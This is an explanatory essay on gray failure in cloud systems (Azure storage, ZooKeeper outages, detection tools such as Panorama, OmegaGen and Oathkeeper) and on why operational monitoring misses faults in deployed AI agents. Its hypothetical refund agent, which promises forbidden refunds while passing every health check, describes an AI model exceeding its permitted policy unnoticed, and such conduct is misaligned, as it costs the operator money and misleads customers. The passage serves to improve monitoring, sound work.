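# Gray failure and differential observability in monitoring deployed AI agents

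## Health checks, gray failure and AI agents: the basic ideas

Gray failure is a term from cloud computing for a fault that harms a system's users while the system's own monitoring shows it as healthy. Huang, Guo and colleagues defined the term in *Gray Failure* (2017), drawing on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. By then, cloud providers were good at replacing machines that crashed, but had much less success with machines that kept running and did their work badly. Huang and colleagues attributed most major breakdowns to these subtler faults. Operators of AI agents now face a similar problem because an agent can answer every request promptly and still tell a customer something false.

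### How operators watch a running service

A cloud service such as an online shop runs on many machines, and its operators use health checks to monitor which ones are fit to take traffic. The simplest health check is a heartbeat, a short message that each component sends at regular intervals. If several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the monitoring software treats the component as dead and restarts or replaces it. Another kind of health check is a probe, in which the monitoring software sends a request and examines the reply. For a web service, it usually looks for status code 200, which means success in HTTP, the protocol of the web. Codes in the 500s mean that the server failed.

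Health checks give a yes or a no, and operators collect numbers alongside them. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of guidance for the engineers who run its services, recommends four measurements for any user-facing system: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how much demand there is), errors (what share of requests fail) and saturation (how full the scarcest resource is). Google relies mostly on white-box monitoring, which uses logs and counters inside the system. It keeps black-box monitoring, which tests from outside what a user would see, for a small number of critical checks.

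A service-level indicator measures the quality of a service, and a service-level objective is the value that the indicator should reach. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives an example in which 99% of calls should complete in under 100 milliseconds. Availability, the most familiar indicator, is often defined as the fraction of well-formed requests that succeed. Engineers describe it by its number of nines, so 99.9% is "three nines". The error budget is the shortfall that an objective permits, so an availability objective of 99.9% allows one failed request in every thousand.

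How operators compute an indicator affects what they can notice. In one of Google's examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take twenty times as long. An alarm based on average latency would miss changes in that slow group, so Google prefers percentiles to averages.

Both chapters recognize that a service can return the wrong thing. Google's definition of an error includes a reply with a success code but the wrong content, and the guidance warns that only end-to-end tests can catch such replies. It also says that correctness should matter in every system, but treats it as usually a property of the data, and so not the reliability engineers' responsibility to guarantee. This division of labor does limited harm in an ordinary web service, because the same code and data mostly produce the same answer, which developers can test before release. Language models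 vary from run to run, so such tests offer less protection.

### Faults that do not stop a component

A crash is easy to handle because the component stops sending heartbeats and a replacement takes over. Engineers call a component fail-stop if it either works correctly or stops. Many standard techniques for surviving faults, such as keeping a backup server ready to take over from a primary one, assume fail-stop behavior. At the other extreme, a component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending contradictory messages to different partners. Huang and colleagues place gray failure between the two, in which a component appears to work but has a serious problem. Typical examples are a network switch that drops packets at random, a disk that sometimes fails to read, and a server so short of memory that it spends its time moving data to and from disk.

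*Gray Failures*, a commentary on the blog Paper Trail, retells the simplest example from the 2017 paper. A service runs two threads (sequences of instructions that a program executes side by side), one to serve requests and one to send heartbeats. A bug blocks the first thread but not the second, so the failure detector keeps receiving heartbeats even though no customer can use the service. Real programs have many more places where this can happen. *Gray Failure*, a talk for reliability engineers by Huang and Li (2024), showed a single server process with 233 live threads.

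"Gray Failure: The Achilles' Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems" (2017) attributes most of the Azure service incidents its authors had seen to gray failure. They based this judgment on their experience working on those systems rather than on a count of incidents.

### The observer, the reactor and the applications

Before 2017 engineers described gray failure in several incompatible ways: as a performance problem, as a bug that comes and goes, as a slow decline. Huang and colleagues replaced these descriptions with a model that depends on who is looking. It has four parts:

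- The **system core** does the work. It may be a storage service, a data center network or a search engine.
- The **observer** gathers evidence about the core, by sending probes or receiving reports, and decides whether the core is healthy.
- The **reactor** acts on the observer's verdict, for instance by restarting a component or routing traffic around it.
- The **applications** are whatever uses the system: a website, an analytics program, another system or a human operator.

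These are roles, and one program can fill two of them. In a data center network, for example, a switch's neighbors act as its observer, the routing protocols act as the reactor, and the applications may include a web server and a search engine.

The applications also gather evidence by using the system. Each forms its own view of whether the system works, based on the slow replies and failed requests it encounters. Researchers call this the application view, but "user's view" is plainer and covers people as well as programs. Differential observability occurs when the parties reach different conclusions about the same system. Gray failure is one form of it, in which the system appears unhealthy to at least one application but healthy to the observer.

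Crossing the two verdicts gives four combinations.

| | Observer finds the system healthy | Observer finds the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **All users find it healthy** | Healthy, or a minor latent fault | Fault tolerance at work, or a false alarm |
| **At least one user finds it unhealthy** | Gray failure | Crash |

A latent fault is one that has not yet affected anyone. Fault tolerance is at work when, for example, a disk breaks, the observer detects the loss, and the service reads the data from a second copy before any user notices. In a crash, both the users and the observer detect the problem, so the reactor can begin repairs. In a gray failure, users are affected but the observer detects no problem, so the reactor, which takes its instructions from the observer, does nothing.

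AWS's *Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, gives an example in which three applications use one system and have average latencies of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. The system's monitor tracks the overall average, 53, and raises an alarm above 60. When the first application's latency rises to 70 milliseconds, the overall average becomes (70 + 53 + 56) / 3, or about 59.7, so no alarm sounds. Yet the first application's latency has risen by 40%, which may be enough to make its requests time out. The monitor is working as designed, but the average hides the first application's slowdown.

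A system can also move between the combinations. The paper's typical case, quoted in the summary *Gray failure* (2017), is a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. At first users are unaffected. Later the shortage slows some users while the health checks still pass. Eventually the program crashes, and the observer and the users both see a failure. The paper also draws on real failures that health checks missed in Azure storage and in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers.

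Huang and colleagues consider it infeasible to remedy this by having the observer measure exactly what users experience, because a cloud platform serves many customers with different workloads, and engineers deliberately build its parts so that none depends on the inner details of another. They instead recommend approximating users' experience with several kinds of signal rather than a bare heartbeat, probes that imitate common uses, reports pooled from many components, and attention to trends over time. The Paper Trail commentary doubts that more signals will help much by themselves. It argues that operators already collect a great many but lack a good way to decide which patterns amount to a failure.

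*Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) raises a more basic objection, that gray failure has a simpler explanation in an incomplete specification. If the designers had written down every behavior they wanted, they would have seen which behaviors their detectors failed to check and added the checks. This is true, but designers of large systems can rarely write such a specification in advance, and engineers can disagree about whether some behavior is a failure. Huang and colleagues mention a network that loses 2% of its packets, which some engineers would call a failure and others would not. Defining gray failure by disagreement between parties lets an operator recognize a problem before anyone has specified it.

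### What changes when the service is an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools and acting on other systems. A tool might be a web search, a database query or a payment function. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. A fault in either the model or the harness can spoil the agent's work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that testing an agent means testing both together.

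A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's model calls, tool calls and results in one task. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. For example, an agent may say at the end of a conversation that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Operators can judge either with fixed rules, human reviewers or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores or classifies another model's output. LLM judges can assess far more free text than human reviewers can, but their scores vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human graders.

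Two kinds of measurement follow from this. An operational signal measures whether the software runs: uptime, latency, error codes, token use (the amount of text a model processes). A behavioral signal measures whether what the agent did and said was correct, permitted and truthful. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction. Its "operational monitoring" checks whether a system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure, and its "functionality monitoring" checks whether the system continues to work as intended. The match is not exact, because NIST puts compliance with rules in a separate category. The report also notes that functionality monitoring is difficult in practice because operators often have no reliable reference answers against which to check a deployed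 system's output.

Current tools mostly record either the first kind of signal or the raw data for the second. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) divides them into infrastructure monitors, which track processor load, memory, latency and the success rate of calls, and tracing platforms for language models, which log prompts, responses and tool calls. According to the paper, a gradual decline in an agent's work does not show up in the infrastructure metrics, and people can find it only by reading logs one at a time. The claim about reading logs is too strong for a team that runs an LLM judge over its traces, but a stored trace becomes a behavioral signal only after a person or a program assesses it.

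It is also hard to decide how much of an agent's activity to assess. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) observes that a single model call gives an operator too little information, a full trace is expensive to examine, and measuring typical behavior reliably would take many repeated runs, which nobody has in production. Errors can also appear long after their cause, as when an agent reads an outdated memory record at step 3 and the task fails at step 18. The paper also states plainly that a 200 status code is no evidence that an agent's answer is correct.

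### A refund agent that passes every check

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's agent handles refund requests from 1,000 customers in one day, one request per customer. Every request returns a success code in under a second, but in 12 of the conversations the agent promises a refund that company policy forbids.

The operational signals show 100% availability, no errors and latency within any reasonable target. If the retailer aims for 99.9% availability, its error budget for the day's 1,000 requests is one failure, and it seems to have used none of it. If a forbidden promise also counts as an error, as Google's wider definition would allow, the success rate for the same requests falls to 98.8%, and the agent has used twelve times its budget.

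The observer finds the system healthy, which leaves two of the four combinations: a latent fault or a gray failure, depending on whether any user has found the agent at fault. By the end of the day perhaps none has, since the 12 customers are pleased. In that case, by the strict definition, the retailer has a latent fault. It becomes a gray failure when the company refuses the first of those refunds and the customer complains, or when the finance staff, who also depend on the agent, find payments they cannot justify. If the company pays and nobody reviews the payments, the fault may stay latent while the loss continues. A cloud customer notices at once when a disk stops responding, but a customer who has been told a refund is coming sees no problem to report.

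The silence span is the time between the first forbidden promise and the moment someone notices. During it, the retailer has what *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) calls a silent failure, one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. Silent failures overlap with gray failures, but a gray failure requires that some user finds the system unhealthy, whereas a silent failure can go unnoticed by everyone. In a similar real case, according to Fortune, Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist.

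The specification objection looks stronger here than it did for the cloud, because the retailer has a written refund policy but no observer that compares the agent's promises with it. The reactor is a harder problem. Restarting a server can clear a blocked thread, but a restarted agent has the same model and instructions, so it or a second copy may well make the same promise. According to Wu, the observer in the cloud lacks a signal, while a language-model system can give it a false one by turning an internal error into fluent, plausible text. Huang and colleagues built their model for components that work badly or stop working, and it is unclear whether it still holds when the fault lies in what an agent decides rather than in whether it runs.

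## Azure storage and ZooKeeper: two cloud failures that health checks missed

Huang and colleagues drew their model from real outages, and the 2024 talk *Gray failure* compares two of them. The monitor in Azure's storage service detected each crash but responded with a repair that did not help, while ZooKeeper's monitor detected nothing. Both services keep copies of their data on other machines, which should have protected their users.

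### The storage node that kept returning to service

Azure's storage service spreads customers' data over many machines, called extent nodes, and keeps copies of each piece on several of them. A stream manager tracks which nodes are healthy and directs new data to those. The users are customers' virtual machines (VMs), rented computers that reach their disks over the network. The stream manager fills two roles in the model because it both checks the nodes' health and acts on the results.

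The trouble started when one node, EN3, ran low on free blocks, the units of disk space in which it stores new data. According to the summary *Gray failure*, a bug kept the manager from detecting the shortage. The authors' 2017 slides for *Gray failure* show what followed:

1. The manager counts EN1, EN2 and EN3 as healthy and lets a write go to all three.
2. EN3 crashes on the write.
3. The manager marks EN3 as down, and EN3 reboots.
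4. EN3 comes back with as little free space as before. The manager sees a running node and counts it as healthy again.
5. Another write arrives, and EN3 crashes again.
6. After repeated crashes the manager concludes that EN3 is broken and removes it.
7. The service rebuilds EN3's lost copies on the remaining nodes. This uses up their free space, and more of them start to fail as EN3 did.

The outage moved back and forth between two of the four combinations of verdicts.

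| Stage | Customers' VMs | Stream manager's verdict | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN3 runs short of space | Some get disk errors | Healthy | Gray failure |
| EN3 crashes and reboots | Some get disk errors | Down | Crash |
| EN3 returns, still short of space | Some get disk errors | Healthy | Gray failure |
| EN3 crashes again and the manager removes it | Some get disk errors | Broken | Crash |
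| Other nodes run short of space | More get disk errors | Healthy | Gray failure |
| The failure spreads through the service | Widespread errors | Failing | Crash |

By the last stage the users and the manager agree, but, as the slides remark, too late.

The manager detected every crash, but it treated any running node as healthy, so after each reboot it had no record of a continuing fault. Rebooting can fix a hung program, but it does not free disk space. Removing EN3 did more harm, because the manager treated a shortage across the whole pool as a defect in one machine. If five equal nodes are each 80% full, their data is enough to fill four nodes, so removing one leaves the others with no free space. In a pool of a hundred such nodes, the first removal raises the others only to about 81%, and the pool fills up after twenty removals. A large pool therefore gives engineers more time to respond,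 provided that they monitor free space as well as the number of running nodes.

The summary suggests in passing that the service needed back-pressure, a way for an overloaded server to make its senders slow down. Back-pressure would probably have stopped the cycle at step 2. It would also have required EN3 to measure and report its own free space, information that the manager's health check lacked.

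### The ZooKeeper leader that answered "imok"

Programs that run on many servers use ZooKeeper to agree on shared facts, such as which server is handling which task. ZooKeeper runs on a small cluster of servers, with one leader and the rest followers. The leader proposes each change to the data, waits for the followers to acknowledge it, and then commits it. The leader and followers also exchange heartbeats. If the leader's heartbeats stop, the followers elect another leader.

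This design handles crashes well. The Apache ZooKeeper administrator's guide says it assumes that only a minority of servers will fail and that the deployed machines operate correctly. The guide defines failure as a machine crashing or a network error cutting it off from the majority. It does not account for a leader that stays connected but stops working.

PagerDuty, whose service alerts engineers to faults in their systems, had such a leader. According to Nadolny's *Debugging Distributed Systems* (2016), ZooKeeper failed there often over five months, and one bug caused many of the failures. Apache ZooKeeper's bug report, *Network issues can cause cluster to hang due to near-deadlock*, explains how the bug worked.

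A leader sometimes sends a follower a snapshot, a full copy of its data. Before the sending thread writes a record to the network, it locks that record so that no other thread can change it partway through. If the follower's machine drops off the network, the write waits for more than 15 minutes under Linux's default settings, and the thread holds the lock the whole time. If a client then tries to change the locked record, the thread that prepares incoming requests also has to wait for the lock, which holds up all later write requests.

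The heartbeat thread needs neither the lock nor the dead connection, so it continues on schedule. The followers keep receiving heartbeats, so they don't hold an election. The cluster makes no progress until the connection times out or someone kills the leader.

An operator who checked the leader by hand with ZooKeeper's "ruok" command would have learned nothing more. A running server replies "imok", and in the 2024 talk the stuck leader does too. The manual page *ZooKeeper Commands* warns that this reply shows only that the server process is active and attached to its network port. Apache ZooKeeper's *ZOOKEEPER 4793*, a report against the much later version 3.9.1, describes automated tools that restart a server only when it fails to answer "ruok". These tools do not restart a server that has entered an error state and can no longer serve anyone, because it still answers "imok". The report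 was still open in April 2024.

The developers fixed the original bug by having the thread copy the record while holding the lock, then release the lock before writing the copy to the network. This removed one way for the request thread to hang, but heartbeats still didn't show whether that thread was working. *The Discovery of Apache ZooKeeper's Poison Packet* (Gilman, 2015) describes how PagerDuty had already encountered the same weakness through an unrelated bug. A damaged packet arrived with a value of about 1.7 gigabytes in its length field. The leader tried to reserve that much memory, failed, and lost the thread that prepares requests. The rest of the process kept running, sending heartbeats and passing the health checks that PagerDuty had set up specifically for ZooKeeper.

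The problem first appeared when clients' requests for locks timed out. Each client also had dozens of open sessions instead of the usual two, so the engineers initially suspected the client software. Restarting the cluster fixed the problem temporarily but destroyed the evidence. The fault returned less than a week later. It took the engineers more than a month to trace the lockups to four bugs, two in ZooKeeper and two in Linux.

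### When more machines mean more failures

A spare machine helps only after something has detected that the first one is failing, which is why the ZooKeeper followers didn't help. Gray failures can also make extra machines a liability, as the 2017 slides show with a data center's core switches, which carry traffic between distant groups of servers. Adding core switches improves availability when one crashes, because the network sends traffic through the others. But the network usually keeps sending traffic through a switch that drops packets at random.

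The effect on users depends on what they are doing. A simple web request crosses one core switch each way, and adding switches hardly changes its chance of meeting a bad one. A search engine splits each query among many servers and waits for all or nearly all of them to reply. Suppose that a query sends m messages and that each takes one of n core switches at random. A message misses a particular switch with probability (n − 1)/n, so the query crosses that switch at least once with probability

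1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

With 20 switches, a single message has a 5% chance of crossing the faulty one, but a query that sends 100 messages has a 99.4% chance of crossing it at least once. One bad switch can therefore slow almost every query.

The number of switches now counts against the user. If each of n components fails a request with probability p, independently of the others, and the request has to pass through all n, then it escapes trouble with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one component fails it is

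1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.1%, this comes to 1% with 10 components, 9.5% with 100 and about 63% with 1,000. A fault rate that looks negligible in each component spoils most requests. (A query with 100 messages cannot cross more than 100 switches in one direction, so for a given query the growth does stop somewhere.)

*Paper review. Gray Failure* objects that this has nothing to do with redundancy, because a redundant system can lose some components without harm, whereas here success depends on all of them. The arithmetic supports the distinction. If either of two components were enough, a request would fail only when both did, with probability p², or one in a million for the same p. But the same switches serve both kinds of application. In the slides, the bad switch disrupts the search engine, while the simple web server and the switch's neighbors detect no problem. An extra switch can therefore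 act as a spare or as another point of failure, depending on traffic that the engineers who install it do not control and may not know about.

### Panorama: collecting the errors that programs keep to themselves

During the ZooKeeper hang, the heartbeats did not reveal the failure, but other programs showed signs of it. In a database that depended on ZooKeeper, requests timed out and piled up, and followers that asked the leader for snapshots got errors. Huang, Guo and colleagues built a system called Panorama to collect such evidence during a failure (*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*, 2018).

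Programs tend to handle errors without reporting them. In ZooKeeper, a follower that receives a faulty snapshot logs a warning and closes the connection. Engineers may gather logs from many machines, but usually only when they are investigating an outage. Huang and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from modular design, in which each component handles its own problems and hides the details from the rest. The *Paper review* recommends that a program that masks a fault should always report it somewhere.

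Panorama adds the error-reporting code automatically, using static analysis, which examines a program's source code without running it. It finds the calls that cross from one process or thread to another and identifies which component makes each request and which responds. It then finds the nearby code that runs when the call fails or the reply is malformed, and inserts code there to report the error. It also inserts reports of successful calls, because judging whether a component is healthy requires evidence of both successes and failures.

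Each report records the reporting component, the component it observed, the time and what the reporter was doing. Panorama shares the report with the other machines that deal with the observed component. To judge whether a component is healthy, it summarizes the recent reports from each source separately, favoring newer ones, and takes a majority of the summaries. Panorama's designers considered simpler rules, but trusting the latest report would miss a component that fails only now and then, and treating any bad report as proof of failure would let one faulty reporter mislead every machine. Reports also expire, so an old fault does not count against a component forever.

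The first version of Panorama missed the damaged-packet failure at PagerDuty. In ZooKeeper, the thread that receives a request puts it in a queue for the next thread and returns immediately. Panorama recorded each of these handovers as a success, although the thread that should have emptied the queue was dead. The queue could hold about two billion requests, so it would not fill up and produce an error. Panorama now marks each such handover as pending, counts it as healthy only when a result comes back, and treats too many pending reports as a sign of failure. A developer has to add annotations for Panorama to recognize these queues. The four systems tested required between 16 and 65 annotations each, and annotating the most demanding one took an author about a day and a half.

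The main test of Panorama reproduced 15 gray failures that had occurred in production in ZooKeeper and three widely used data-storage systems, HDFS, HBase and Cassandra. All had seriously disrupted service while the failing component looked healthy. Panorama detected every failure within 0.2 to 7 seconds. Each system's built-in detector and two stronger crash detectors from the research literature together found only one within five minutes. They detected it after 86 seconds, when the fault had grown into a complete failure.

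In one ZooKeeper case, a faulty disk in the leader locked up the cluster, mainly affecting writes, so users saw different symptoms depending on their requests. A test client that mixed reads with writes saw some requests succeed and others time out, but Panorama reported the leader as unhealthy throughout. It traced the fault to the thread that writes out the leader's data and withdrew the report soon after the fault cleared.

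Panorama raised few false alarms in normal operation. Over 25 hours of monitoring ZooKeeper, it issued 797,219 verdicts, of which 705 were unhealthy, all in the first 22 seconds while the cluster was starting up. Its majority voting corrects the errors of individual reporters but not an error that most of them share. In tests with overloaded followers, a single follower's incorrect report about the leader did not affect the verdict, but when many followers were overloaded at once, Panorama judged a healthy leader to be unhealthy.

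Panorama added less than 3% to the latency of every system tested. A ZooKeeper write, for example, went from 1,435 to 1,475 microseconds. Most of the inserted code runs only when something goes wrong, and Panorama batches the frequent reports of success. Without these optimizations, the overhead reached 18%.

These results are strong, but the test favored Panorama because its developers knew the failures beforehand. The 15 cases included a corrupted-packet failure like the one that had forced them to redesign the tool. The experiment shows that ordinary errors between components contain enough evidence to reveal many gray failures, but it shows less about how many unfamiliar ones Panorama would miss. Panorama also detects failures without tracking which fault caused which. In the Azure storage case, it could have reported the disk errors early, but a manager that responded by removing EN3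 would have started the same cascade sooner.

### Four principles, and a gap that remains

The 2024 talk turns the earlier recommendations into four principles: close the observation gap, approximate the application's view, use the power of scale, and use patterns over time.

Measuring free space would have closed the observation gap for EN3. Azure now lets customers report VM problems through an API, runs its own test workloads, and checks both against failures in the underlying machines. Even the right measurement may not trigger an alarm. Huang and colleagues cite a 2012 AWS outage that began with a memory leak. AWS was monitoring memory use, but no alarm went off because AWS had found it hard to set accurate thresholds in a system that kept changing.

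When a probe is meant to approximate the application's view, its route matters as much as what it checks. In another Azure failure in the 2017 slides, some VMs lost their network connections, but the software inside them reported its health to the host machine over a local channel. The host kept receiving heartbeats, so nobody acted until customers complained that they could not log in. A probe sent over the network would have failed, as the customers' logins did. Where privacy rules or cost prevent Azure from measuring inside a VM, it estimates the effect on the VM from outside. For instance, if a software update briefly freezes a host's network, Azure can infer that reads and writes in the VMs may have timed out.

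Combining data from many components helps because each one has information about only part of the system. When a VM crashes because it cannot reach its disk, the failure detector for the computing machines may attribute the crash to the VM, and Azure's computing, storage and network teams have blamed one another for such incidents. *Deepview*, which Azure uses, pools disk failures from many VMs and identifies the shared component that best explains them. It cut the number of unexplained disk failures from tens of thousands to several hundred, reduced the time to detect an incident to under 10 minutes, and uncovered gray failures in storage. Azure's Gandalf applies the same principle to software updates.

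Patterns over time help detect faults that grow slowly. A memory leak may last for weeks, and on any one day its effect can be smaller than the normal variation in workload. Azure's leak detector, RESIN, therefore looks at trends across many machines.

The authors concede, as they did in 2017, that no combination of these measures can completely remove differential observability. The best place for a shared observer is also uncertain. An observer close to the core of the system may not see what users see, while one close to the users may detect a fault late because the layers in between retry failed requests and hide the early signs. The authors favor a separate monitoring layer outside the core but connected to the observer or the reactor.

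They also distinguish gray failures that exist only because the observer monitors poorly from those that no single observer could detect. The two outages at the start of this section belong mostly to the first kind. Checking free space would have exposed EN3's condition, and a test write would have exposed the stuck ZooKeeper leader. Many of the other failures they investigated were discovered only when someone combined reports from several components, none of which had enough evidence on its own to justify an alarm.

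## Slow hardware, partial failures and silent rule violations: what later studies found

Huang and colleagues based their 2017 argument on experience and a handful of incidents. Later researchers collected about a hundred cases per study and described three problems that need different detectors: hardware that slows down, programs in which one part stops working, and software that violates its own guarantees without raising an error. Peng Huang, the lead author of the 2017 paper, co-wrote both software studies, and a separate group carried out the hardware study.

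### Hardware that slows down instead of stopping

Fail-slow hardware keeps running, but well below its expected speed. In *Fail-Slow at Scale*, Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues (2018) collected 114 reports of it from 14 companies, universities and national laboratories, up from 101 reports in an earlier version of the study. Engineers wrote the reports from memory, and they remembered these incidents because the effects were severe. Each institution reported a given cause only once, so the study shows how such faults arise but not how often.

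Disks, memory, processors and network equipment all appear in the reports. Device errors and wear account for 45 of the 125 causes, and faulty firmware for 21. Many of the other causes were outside the device. In one data center, a fan failed, the remaining fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks. In another case, the hardware slowed only at high altitude, so the manufacturer spent months failing to reproduce the problem at sea level.

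Some slowdowns began as small errors that the device corrected without reporting them. A disk retries a failed read, and memory corrects flipped bits. These repairs take little time while errors are rare. When errors become common, the device spends much of its time on repairs, but the software using it can detect only the slowdown. Gunawi and colleagues therefore want devices to send a warning when repairs become frequent.

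A single slow part can hold up many healthy machines. When one network card's speed fell from a gigabit to a kilobit per second, it slowed a cluster of 100 machines. The study explains how this happens in Hadoop, which splits large jobs among many machines. Workers in the second stage of a job fetch data from every machine in the first stage, so a slow card on one first-stage machine delays them all. Hadoop starts replacements for workers that lag behind the rest, but here they all lag equally, so it starts none. The delayed workers keep occupying healthy machines, so new jobs cannot begin. In an experiment with 30 machines, one bad card cut the cluster's output from 170 jobs an hour to one within four hours. Hadoop could have identified the card by comparing individual transfers instead of whole workers.

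Operators took weeks or months to find the faulty part in 41% of the cases, hours or days in 21%, and minutes in only 1%. The time is unknown for the rest. These times include everything up to the identification of the faulty part. The silence span ends when anyone notices a problem, so it was probably shorter in many cases.

### One broken part in a running program

In *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) studied programs that fail as the ZooKeeper leader did, with one part broken and the rest still running. They took 20 cases from each of five systems: ZooKeeper, the database Cassandra, the file system HDFS, the Apache web server and the cluster manager Mesos. All the cases came from bug reports that developers had marked as critical, and they excluded complete crashes.

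In 48 of the 100 failures, a function got stuck, and in 17 it became extremely slow. Another 15 were silent, meaning the program lost or corrupted data or returned wrong results. A particular environment, input or fault in another process triggered 71 of the failures, so they would have been hard to expose in tests before release. In 68 cases, the program needed a restart or a repair to recover. The median diagnosis took six days and five hours.

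Lou and colleagues built a tool called OmegaGen that reads a program's source code and generates watchdogs for it. A watchdog is a small checker that runs inside the program and imitates its riskier operations. OmegaGen works in five steps:

1. It finds the code that runs continuously and skips one-off tasks.
2. It marks the operations that depend on the environment, such as writing to a disk, waiting for a lock or using the network.
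3. It removes most of the remaining code, which leaves a much shorter program with the same structure.
4. It adds hooks to the original program that give the watchdog the data currently in use.
5. It adds checks that report an error, a marked slowdown or an operation that takes more than four seconds.

The watchdog works on copies of the data and writes to its own test files, so it does not damage the real ones. But it shares the program's memory and disks, so it tends to encounter the same problems. For the ZooKeeper snapshot bug, a watchdog that imitated writing a record reported the hang after about four seconds.

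The researchers reproduced 22 real failures in six systems. The watchdogs detected 20 of them, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds, and identified the exact faulty instruction in 11 cases. Four other kinds of detector together caught 14. One of these, based on Panorama, checked the responses that clients received and missed 68% of the failures, mostly because they affected internal tasks and had not yet affected clients. Panorama had detected every failure in its own developers' test, so such a tool's score depends heavily on which failures the researchers choose.

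OmegaGen also found a new bug that sometimes made a ZooKeeper cluster hang while the administrator's tool showed the leader as working. The leader was holding a lock while it wrote out a list of access permissions, the same mistake developers had already fixed in the snapshot code. The watchdogs reduced the systems' throughput by 5.0% to 6.6%. They raised no false alarms under steady load. Under heavy load, about 1% of checks raised false alarms, but nearly all of these disappeared when the watchdog ran a second check to confirm the fault.

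Other researchers look for such bugs before release. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (2024) describes Legolas, a tool that injects faults during testing. It found 20 new bugs in the latest releases of six extensively tested systems.

OmegaGen detects a failure only when an operation hangs, slows down or raises an error. It is generally ineffective against the silent failures in the sample, because a watchdog that imitates a wrong calculation cannot detect that the answer is wrong.

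### Software that breaks its promises

Lou, Jing and Huang studied those silent failures in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (2022). A system's semantics are the guarantees it makes about what its operations do. In a silent semantic violation, the system breaks a guarantee but keeps running without signaling an error.

ZooKeeper, for example, lets a program create an ephemeral node, an entry that should disappear when the program's session ends. Other programs use these entries to find available servers. In one production failure, a server crashed but its entry remained, so clients kept trying to connect to the crashed server. ZooKeeper answered every query promptly, but the information was out of date.

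The researchers sampled bug reports from nine systems and kept the 747 that described potential production failures. Silent violations made up 39% of these on average, ranging from 20% in the database MongoDB to 57% in the search engine Elasticsearch. The earlier figure of 15% is lower partly because it counts only partial failures that developers had marked as critical. MongoDB's share may be low because it leaves many internal checks on in production. A failed check crashes the program, and an ordinary health check can detect the crash.

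Lou and colleagues then examined 109 of the violations closely. Several of their findings contradict what an engineer might expect:

- In 87% of the cases the system broke a guarantee that its documentation or settings stated explicitly.
- In 68% the guarantee had existed since the first stable release.
- In 73% the developers already had a test that covered it.
- In 40% the system honored the guarantee at first and broke it later, so a single check at the start would have missed the violation.

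The tests failed to prevent these violations because each tried a few examples under one configuration and one timing. In 34 cases, users described how they had noticed the problem, and every time the clue came from somewhere else, such as an error in another request or an odd entry in a log. The sample could not include violations that nobody noticed.

Silent violations are the nearest precedent for a misbehaving agent such as the refund agent, which also broke a written rule. Lou and colleagues separate them from gray failures because a gray failure usually leaves a generic trace, such as a timeout, whereas recognizing a silent violation requires knowing what the system is supposed to guarantee. If gray failure is defined by conflicting verdicts, a silent violation becomes one once a user finds the system at fault. Violations by agents are harder to check for, because a program can easily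 check whether ZooKeeper deleted an entry, but deciding whether a sentence promises a refund takes interpretation.

### How Oathkeeper learns rules from old bugs

Writing a check for every guarantee by hand would take too long, because a system like HDFS has thousands of interfaces. Lou and colleagues' tool, Oathkeeper, instead extracts rules from bugs developers have already fixed. After fixing a bug, developers usually add a regression test, which checks that the same bug does not return. Oathkeeper runs this test on the fixed and buggy versions and records the events in each run. It then searches the fixed version's run for relationships between events that match one of 18 templates, such as "every A is followed by a B".

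As a simplified example, suppose the fixed version closes a session, deletes its entry, takes a snapshot, then closes a second session and deletes its entry. The buggy version does the same but omits the last deletion. Three rules of the form "every A is followed by a B" fit the fixed run, and Oathkeeper keeps only one.

| Candidate rule | In the buggy run | In the system's other tests | Result |
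|---|---|---|---|
| A deletion follows every closed session | Broken | Holds | Kept |
| A closed session follows every snapshot | Holds | Not needed | Dropped |
| A deletion follows every snapshot | Broken | Broken | Dropped |

The second rule is unrelated to the bug, since it also holds in the buggy version. The third is a coincidence, which Oathkeeper detects when another test takes a snapshot and deletes nothing. The remaining rule includes neither the cause of the bug nor the input that triggered it, so it can catch a later bug that violates the same guarantee in a different way.

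Oathkeeper extracted 1,644 rules from 26 old failures in ZooKeeper, HDFS and the messaging system Kafka. The researchers tested the rules on seven failures that appeared 9 to 34 months after the old ones and had different causes. The rules detected six of the seven, in 0.91 seconds on average, and slowed the systems by 1.27%. Between 4% and 12% of the rules activated under normal workloads raised false alarms, depending on the system.

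The researchers chose the seven failures because they broke promises related to the old ones, and acknowledge that Oathkeeper is probably less effective for promises that no earlier bug has broken. A later tool, T2C, depends less on earlier bugs because it also uses ordinary tests. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes how T2C takes the checking part of a test, replaces fixed values such as a file name with variables, and works out when the check should apply. T2C turned 672 tests from four systems into checkers, which detected 15 of 20 reproduced silent failures. Developers had written most of the relevant tests long before the failures occurred.

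TrainCheck applies a similar method to the training of AI models, where a bug can spoil a model while the training run continues normally. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool learns rules from correct training runs, such as the rule that copies of the same weights on different processors should stay identical. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step and found six unknown bugs in popular training software. Its rules concern the training program, so a training run can satisfy all of them and still produce a model that behaves badly.

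### Comparing machines across a fleet

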